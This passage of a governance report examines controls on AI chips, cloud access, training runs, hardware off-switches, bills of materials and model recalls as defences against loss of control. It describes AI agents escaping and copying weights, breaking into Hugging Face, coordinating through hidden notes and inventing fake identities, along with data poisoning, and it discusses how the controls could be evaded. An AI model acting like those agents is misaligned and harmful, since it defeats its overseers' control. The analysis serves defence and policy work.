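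In March, the main US chip industry association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

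Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as xAI had at its Colossus site alone in 2024. Tracking customers who cooperate is also much easier than tracking smugglers, who have a strong incentive to disconnect the chips.

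### Customer checks by cloud companies

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

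The rule also covers chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such a customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers have to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide that information, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

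The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for training, 750 chips would take

10²⁵ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or a little over a year, to perform 10²⁵ operations. That is the training size above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A model ten times larger would take more than ten years. The rule therefore leaves room for modest training runs but not for frontier ones.

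Customer checks could also obstruct an agent that has escaped. If the insurer's agent copied its weights out of the company, it would need somewhere to run, and rented servers would be an obvious choice. Cloud companies can make this harder by verifying each customer's identity, although the agent in AISI's test easily invented fake people. The November rule would probably miss an escaped agent because a copy may need only a few dozen chips. A rule that caught it would need a much lower threshold, which would affect many more innocent customers.

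Cloud companies could also look for suspicious patterns of use. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. Its accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

### Reporting large training runs

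Reporting requirements are the measure most directly aimed at dangerous models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. This gives regulators a reason to ask questions early, which could help them notice problems sooner, although reporting alone does not prevent harm.

The United States had a similar requirement under a 2023 executive order. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak rate of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements between AISI and developers.

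According to Ansari, all three approaches rely on figures that companies report themselves. A regulator could still check these figures roughly. At the rate assumed above, 20,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so a developer with that much hardware and a matching electricity bill would struggle to claim that its run stayed below the EU threshold. The developer might say that it used the chips for something else, such as climate modelling, and power use alone can't show whether that is true. No published study measures how often relying on power use would lead to false accusations.

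### Can developers get around the controls?

Smuggling is a serious problem. US prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally moving $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. If a GPU and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be about 62,500 GPUs, nearly four times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. But these are allegations, and the total may include other equipment.

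*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chip smuggling as somewhat encouraging. Companies got around the first export controls legally, then turned to smuggling after BIS tightened the definitions in October 2023, so the new definitions apparently covered the right chips. Smuggled chips probably also cost more and come without the maker's support. Export controls can still slow a developer down even if some chips get through, but they can't recover chips that have already arrived.

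The controls also become weaker as developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took C operations to train, a rule covers training runs above T, and the computing needed for that ability halves every h years. The ability falls below the threshold after

t = h log₂(C / T)

If C is 10²⁶, T is 10²⁵ and the halving time h is assumed to be one year, the rule covers that ability for 3.3 years. Ansari reports that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more routine models. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would ease the burden on their developers, but in this example the rule could stop covering the ability almost immediately.

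The reply is that better methods also make the largest models more capable, so new abilities should still tend to appear first in large training runs, where regulators can see them. This would usefully give people a few years to prepare before the same abilities became cheap, but it would not provide lasting control.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that a limit on computing power restrains frontier research, but that the amount of computing is a poor measure of how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon. Sastry and colleagues also warn about small, specialised models with dangerous abilities. This criticism is probably weaker for loss of control, since an agent that can evade its operators across many systems is more likely to need broad ability than a tool built for one kind of attack.

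Open-weight models further limit the value of controlling frontier training. If their developers are six months behind the leading companies, a rule that covers only the leaders delays the public release of a dangerous ability by six months at most. The gap may be smaller for some tasks, since Anthropic found that a model from Moonshot, a maker of open-weight models, could repeat the security demonstration that led to Fable 5's suspension. But open-weight developers also need large clusters, so the same rules could apply to them before they release a model.

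After a model's weights are released, the remaining physical limit on its use is the hardware needed to run copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats this as a reason to govern chips instead of access to weights. Chip controls could keep someone from running a million copies of a model, but not from running a single copy.

Controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October. Its lost sales don't show how many Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers are expanding but still depend on foreign tools. That dependence gives the Match Act some leverage and may encourage China to develop its own tools.

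Chinese-made substitutes are a particular problem for safety mechanisms built into chips, because China could leave the mechanisms out. Ansari cites an estimate that a full version of such a mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, a few American and allied companies may no longer control the supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that China might follow if the United States began to treat advanced chips like nuclear material, but this would require some trust between the two countries.

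### Remote disabling

The simplest way to halt an AI system from outside is to cut the power to its data centre, including the backup supply. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power use or with thermal imaging. The main drawback is that cutting the power also stops everything else in the building, so the most dangerous AI work shouldn't share a site with hospital records.

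An off-switch built into a chip would matter when nobody can or will cut the power, for instance if thieves have taken the chip or a developer refuses an order to stop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computing. When a licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets another.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each guarding some operation that the chip needs. A block works as follows:

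1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working again.

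The chip stops if it does not receive approval, so the switch works even if thieves disconnect the chip from the internet. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Nobody had built a working prototype of this kind of mechanism, according to a review that Ansari cites, so it couldn't have stopped any of the agents in 2026. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could limit how much computing the chip does, but Ansari considers them the weakest option because people can access them through the firmware.

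The off-switch could also create the kind of shared failure that the four-premise argument describes. An attacker who stole the authoriser's key could keep chips running after a regulator ordered a shutdown. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Blocking only the licences would also stop the chips, but more slowly.

Petrie suggests several protections:

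- The authoriser keeps backup keys in different places.
- Different batches of chips use different keys.
- Several independent parties have to approve each licence.
- Licences last for days, so a short network failure doesn't matter.

A licence that allows three days of work also lets a dangerous agent keep running for up to three days after the authoriser refuses a new one. Licences that last an hour would stop the agent much sooner, but if the authorisation service failed for 15 hours, as AWS did in October 2025, every chip would stop.

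Dividing the key among several parties helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose five organisations hold parts of the key and any three can issue a licence. If each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that an attacker breaks into at least three is about one in 100,000. If all five use the same security software and that software has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk is at least 0.1%, a hundred times higher. The parties should therefore have different software as well as different owners.

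### China's dispute with Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. A backdoor here is a hidden way to access or control the chip. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

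In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied the allegation and argued that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and people distrusted it because the government could gain access. By 12 August, Beijing was urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

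The episode shows that a location requirement can make buyers suspect a kill switch even where none exists. A proposal to track chips is not evidence that existing chips contain one. Both sides had other interests in the dispute, since China wants to buy fewer American chips and Nvidia wants to sell more.

Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch that one party controls. Petrie's design answers part of that argument because it is public and can divide control among several parties, but the chip's owner still can't overrule them. Nvidia also notes that its GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, which would exempt most of those devices.

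For now, governments would do better to make sure that someone can quickly cut the power to large AI data centres. A built-in switch is worth developing for the biggest clusters, but requiring it on every chip before anyone has tested it against determined attackers would create a new danger.

### Rivals or runaway systems?

Most of the American measures aim to keep computing power from China, which has little to do with losing control of AI systems. Asking whether each measure would have affected the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face helps to show this.

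| Measure | What triggers it | Would it have affected OpenAI's agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and tools | The destination or the buyer | No |
| Location checks | A chip in the wrong place | No |
| The November rule on data centres | A customer headquartered in a restricted country | No |
| EU rules for large models | The size of the training run | Possibly, if they covered a model still in testing |
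| Chip licences | Whatever the authoriser decides | Yes, if they existed, though OpenAI could already stop the agents |

Among the rules on computing power discussed here, only the EU's clearly serves the second purpose. The EU Code covers loss of control, and the threshold applies to developers from any country.

One US export restriction aimed at rivals might incidentally have helped keep AI systems under control. In January 2025, the government restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which gave developers another reason to guard against theft. The government never enforced the restriction, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The government can still require a licence for a particular model, as it did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but that doesn't oblige a developer to look for dangers.

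Measures against rivals can also affect safety indirectly. If American companies have a longer lead over Chinese ones, they can more easily pause when a test goes badly, but the export controls don't require them to. The controls may also make it harder to negotiate an agreement that binds both countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international body set the limits on chip sales instead. Export controls could then target dangerous training runs wherever they take place, but China and the United States would both have to accept the same checks on their data centres.

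## Controls on data, models and software

Export rules can delay a shipment of chips, but anyone with an internet connection can copy a dataset, a model or a software package in minutes. Controls on these components therefore work differently. Some make suppliers disclose what they used, so that buyers can avoid a bad component or find it later. Others let someone withdraw a component once it turns out to be faulty or malicious.

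### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a program. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners set out what the list should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). An AI bill of materials adds the models and data. The main official guidance on it, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), lists 50 voluntary fields in seven groups.

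The insurer's vendor might fill in the list for its claims agent like this:

| Group | What the vendor could enter | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, date, tool used, digital signature | Nothing important |
| System | Claims-software agent, version 4.2; reads bug reports, edits and deploys code; connects to the code repository and claims database | How much the agent may do without approval |
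| Models | Base model's name, version and developer; the vendor's fine-tuning; the hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does | Which older models helped train the base model |
| Datasets | The vendor's insurance code, with its source, licence and hash | The base model's pretraining data |
| Infrastructure | LiteLLM and every other package, with exact versions; a link to a hardware list | Hardware details that the cloud company keeps private |
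| Security | Staff approval for changes to partner banks' records; a link to known vulnerabilities | Whether the controls work |
| Performance | Uptime; results of tests with hidden malicious instructions | Behaviour after a trigger that nobody tested |

The vendor can't fill the most important gaps alone, because many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026, *Driving AI Transparency*). Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown", which would at least show the insurer that it can't tell whether its agent and its monitor learned from the same older model.

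The G7 group considered a field for how autonomous a system is but decided against a separate one, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. This is a serious omission for loss of control. There is also no field for the passwords an agent could find, and the insurer's agent got into the partner bank with a forgotten one. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that most organisations can't say what their AI systems have access to. They report that machine accounts and keys outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. A list of an agent's credentials would probably do more to help its operators keep control than another field about its data.

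### Which failures it would have revealed

Composer 2 is the easiest case for a bill of materials. An accurate entry for the base model would have told customers on launch day that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and they would have known not to choose Kimi as an independent monitor. But Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement, and it could have left Kimi out of a bill of materials too.

When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, a company with a bill of materials could have checked whether it had the package, which many companies had never chosen themselves. But the malicious versions were online for three hours at most, so a list made once a week could have missed them, showing a clean version before the attack and a clean one after it. Companies would need a new list for every build. In October, the list would have shown the right name, the right version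 and a valid signature, so companies would have had no cause for alarm until LiteLLM announced the problem.

Planted web pages are even harder to detect. An inventory entry for "Common Crawl" is accurate whether or not the crawl contains 250 poisoned documents, and a matching hash confirms only that everyone received the same data, including any poisoned documents.

The G7 fields would only partly help with the preference for owls that passed through filtered numbers. The fields cover which models a supplier used for distillation and how it made any synthetic data, so a complete list would name the teacher model and could describe the filter. The list would not reveal the preference, but if someone later discovered that the teacher was misaligned, the developer could use it to look up every student trained on the teacher's outputs.

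A bill of materials would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It could have listed OpenAI's package server, but it would not have shown that agents were leaving each other notes there. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a bill of materials records what a system consists of and can't fully capture what the system is doing at a given moment.

### Duties in the European Union

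Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, which usually means the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, which regulators can request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
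- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These rules have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

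The Code of Practice gives developers that follow it a standard documentation form and deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in a break-in on 20 July 2026, nine days after they began it, so a strict reporting deadline would not have made up for the slow detection.

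Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't require a bill of materials as such. Its most detailed documentation rules, in Annex IV, apply to high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for those systems until December 2027 or later. The rules probably wouldn't cover the insurer's agent anyway, because software maintenance generally doesn't count as high-risk, although software that sets the price of life insurance does.

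A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computing used for the modification and C_orig the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate C_orig, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

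Cursor says about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as went into the base, or about nine times the threshold, so it should count as a provider if it sells the model in the EU.

The insurer's vendor is far below the line. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model takes

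6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 1/8,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds. Yet Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples. The rule is based on how much computing a company used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. But a lower threshold would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. It would make more sense to require anyone who sells a fine-tuned agent to repeat its shutdown tests, however little computing the fine-tuning took.

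### Buying rules and state laws in the United States

US federal rules work largely through purchasing, and the clearest one is based on a model's origin. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the defence department 30 days to require the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. Contractors also may not use it in their work for the department. The text is in AGORA's unofficial copy, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The law firm Freshfields says the act's bans also cover contracts with intelligence agencies.

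For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the section only requires the defence secretary to consider guidance against models that pose a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a broader ban than the one in the statute, covering systems from all four countries. The secretary can waive a ban for research, testing, military operations or mission-critical work.

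The ban is awkward to apply to real models. It covers the small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, because DeepSeek developed it. But if an American company fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights and sold the result, the section leaves unclear whether DeepSeek would still count as the developer. A contractor could use Composer 2 unless the secretary had issued guidance against Moonshot's models. Contractors therefore need to know a model's ancestry, which is the information that most often gets lost.

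Section 1513, a separate provision, may do more about tampering. It orders cyber and physical security standards for the department's AI, and Lawfare reports that these will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. The standards could catch a compromised American component, which a ban based on origin would let through.

Two California laws also apply to suppliers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins of July 2026 would not have qualified on that ground. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and state whether they used synthetic data. It also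 applies to companies that substantially modify a system through fine-tuning, but only for products offered to the public, so it may not cover the insurer's agent.

### Who can stop a spreading fault

| Point | Who acts | Main costs | How quickly it stops a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Crawl operators, publishers, annotation firms | Records for every source; loss of useful text | At the next training run, often months away |
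| Base-model developers | The company that trains the model | Testing; lost business during a withdrawal | Within hours if hosted; never completely if open-weight |
| Model and package hosts | Hugging Face, PyPI, npm, GitHub | Scanning, staff, mistaken removals | Often within a day, for new downloads only |
| Deployers | The insurer and its vendor | Late updates, staff time, interrupted service | Within minutes, at one company |

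Data suppliers and developers can do the most to secure training data before training starts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends a manifest that records each source's version, origin, checksums, token count and processing steps. It also recommends protecting the record of how much each source contributed, because someone could change a model's behaviour just by altering those proportions. If a developer later learns that a website was poisoned, the manifest shows which training runs used it. The models from those runs keep what they learned from it until the developer retrains or withdraws them.

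Package hosts can remove a malicious version for all users at once, and the sooner they do, the fewer downloads it gets. If a package is downloaded r times an hour and a malicious version stays online for T hours, that version can be downloaded up to rT times. Before attackers compromised it, Microsoft's agent-framework package had 192,534 downloads a month, or about 267 an hour. At that rate, a malicious version could reach about 800 downloads in three hours, or about 130 in half an hour. The number of affected companies would be smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

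A deployer can protect itself from many such attacks by waiting a few days before installing new releases. Both sets of malicious LiteLLM versions, and the package that Mythos 5 published, were offline within a day, so a company that waited three days would have avoided all of them. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the rule needs an exception for urgent ones. If every company waited, attacks that only show up in use might go unnoticed for longer, though security companies that scan new releases would still catch some. Waiting doesn't help with an MCP server that runs on its publisher's machines, because the publisher can change it at any time without issuing a release.

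The insurer can protect itself fastest by cancelling its agent's passwords, but that doesn't protect other companies with the same fault. A host can stop further downloads for all of them at once, and each deployer then has to deal with the copies it already has.

### Recalling a model

The effect of a recall depends on where the weights are. A developer can centrally withdraw a model that customers reach through an application programming interface (API), as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A host can delete a weights file, which stops new downloads from that site, but the developer can only ask people who have already downloaded the weights to delete them.

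Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could work within hours for a hosted model, but for an open-weight one it would mostly prevent new copies. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, recounts how the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023 and appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face. Sites can take down such copies, but not those on private machines.

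A faulty update can do great damage even when its supplier withdraws it quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, many of which staff had to repair by hand. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion, well above the $1.4 billion boundary that Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute the outage to an "ungoverned automated agent", which overstates the autonomy of a software update, but the outage is still good evidence of how much harm a shared component can do before a recall takes effect.

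### Warnings and shared incidents

A revocation notice is a signed message telling everyone who holds a file to stop trusting it. Ordinary software already has working versions of this. Operating systems check the certificates that identify apps as genuine, which is why OpenAI could replace its certificates after the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. Public databases also warn about vulnerable packages.

Revocation notices for flawed models are not in common use. A notice could identify the bad file by its hash, but quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, so the notice would miss every derived copy. Identifying those copies would require records of which models were derived from which, but most Hugging Face repositories don't provide this information. Programs that run downloaded models also don't generally check for such notices. No one has published a test of a revocation notice that covers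 a flawed model's descendants.

Incident sharing has a better record, though mostly an informal one. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own test runs, and within days it found three break-ins that it hadn't known about. The disclosure came late, however. An OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board in May, but nobody outside the company heard about it. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, which tested how people would share information in an invented emergency.

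Antitrust law may discourage rivals from talking to each other. Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have exempted companies that share information about AI security risks in good faith or coordinate delays to reduce those risks. Such an exemption could make a joint pause easier, but regulators would have to check that companies didn't use security as an excuse to hold back cheaper competitors.

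### Paperwork, volunteers and powerful hosts

Critics can fairly object that a bill of materials may be complete and still tell buyers very little. In the largest study so far, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored below 46.6, because the tool always fills in basics such as the model's name and version. The more informative fields were much emptier:

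| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Some of this is probably due to the tool, which found an intended use for none of the 97,940 models, although many model cards describe one. But apart from checking descriptions for placeholder text, the researchers checked only whether a field was filled in, so accurate information in the other fields could be less common than these figures suggest.

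Outsiders can verify some of what a supplier declares about a model. A buyer could run a derivation test on the model's outputs to see whether the declared base model is plausible. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which generates and signs the model's bill of materials during training so that the supplier can't change it later without detection. The signed record still contains whatever the supplier fed into the training system. Verification is most advanced for files and weakest for behaviour, which matters most for control.

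Maintainers of open-source projects have a different complaint. Many are unpaid, and a long form could drive them away. Automation can do some of the work. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company in which web scraping and public interfaces filled in 40% of the fields for other people's models. Someone would still have to research the other 60% or mark them as unknown. Friedman and Leiserson suggest putting the duty on the seller of a product, who would have to know what is in it and answer customers' questions about it. The payment-card industry already requires a similar inventory of software components. Making the seller responsible is fairer because the insurer's vendor earns money from the package, while the volunteer who maintains it does not.

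Buyers may have enough influence to make this work. In research by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and 28% of the participating organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The supporting survey had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so these percentages may represent very few people.

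There is still no evidence that bills of materials prevent harm. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects them to speed up the response to security breaches but offers no measurement. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list isn't enough unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The case for action by package hosts is stronger, because PyPI repeatedly cut off malicious packages in 2026.

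That success gives hosts more power and makes them a chokepoint that others could exploit. An intruder at Hugging Face could replace a popular model or delete its clean version, and a government could press the company to remove a file for political reasons. Hosts can reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve a major removal, making the reason public and letting publishers appeal. During a fast-moving attack, they could quarantine a file first and review the decision afterwards, since a quarantine is easy to reverse.

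The insurer can also keep its own copy of each model and package it depends on, checked against the original hash. These copies protect the insurer if a host fails or removes a file by mistake. But a copy would also keep running after the host removed the original for good reason, so someone at the insurer has to receive the host's warnings and have the authority to act on them.
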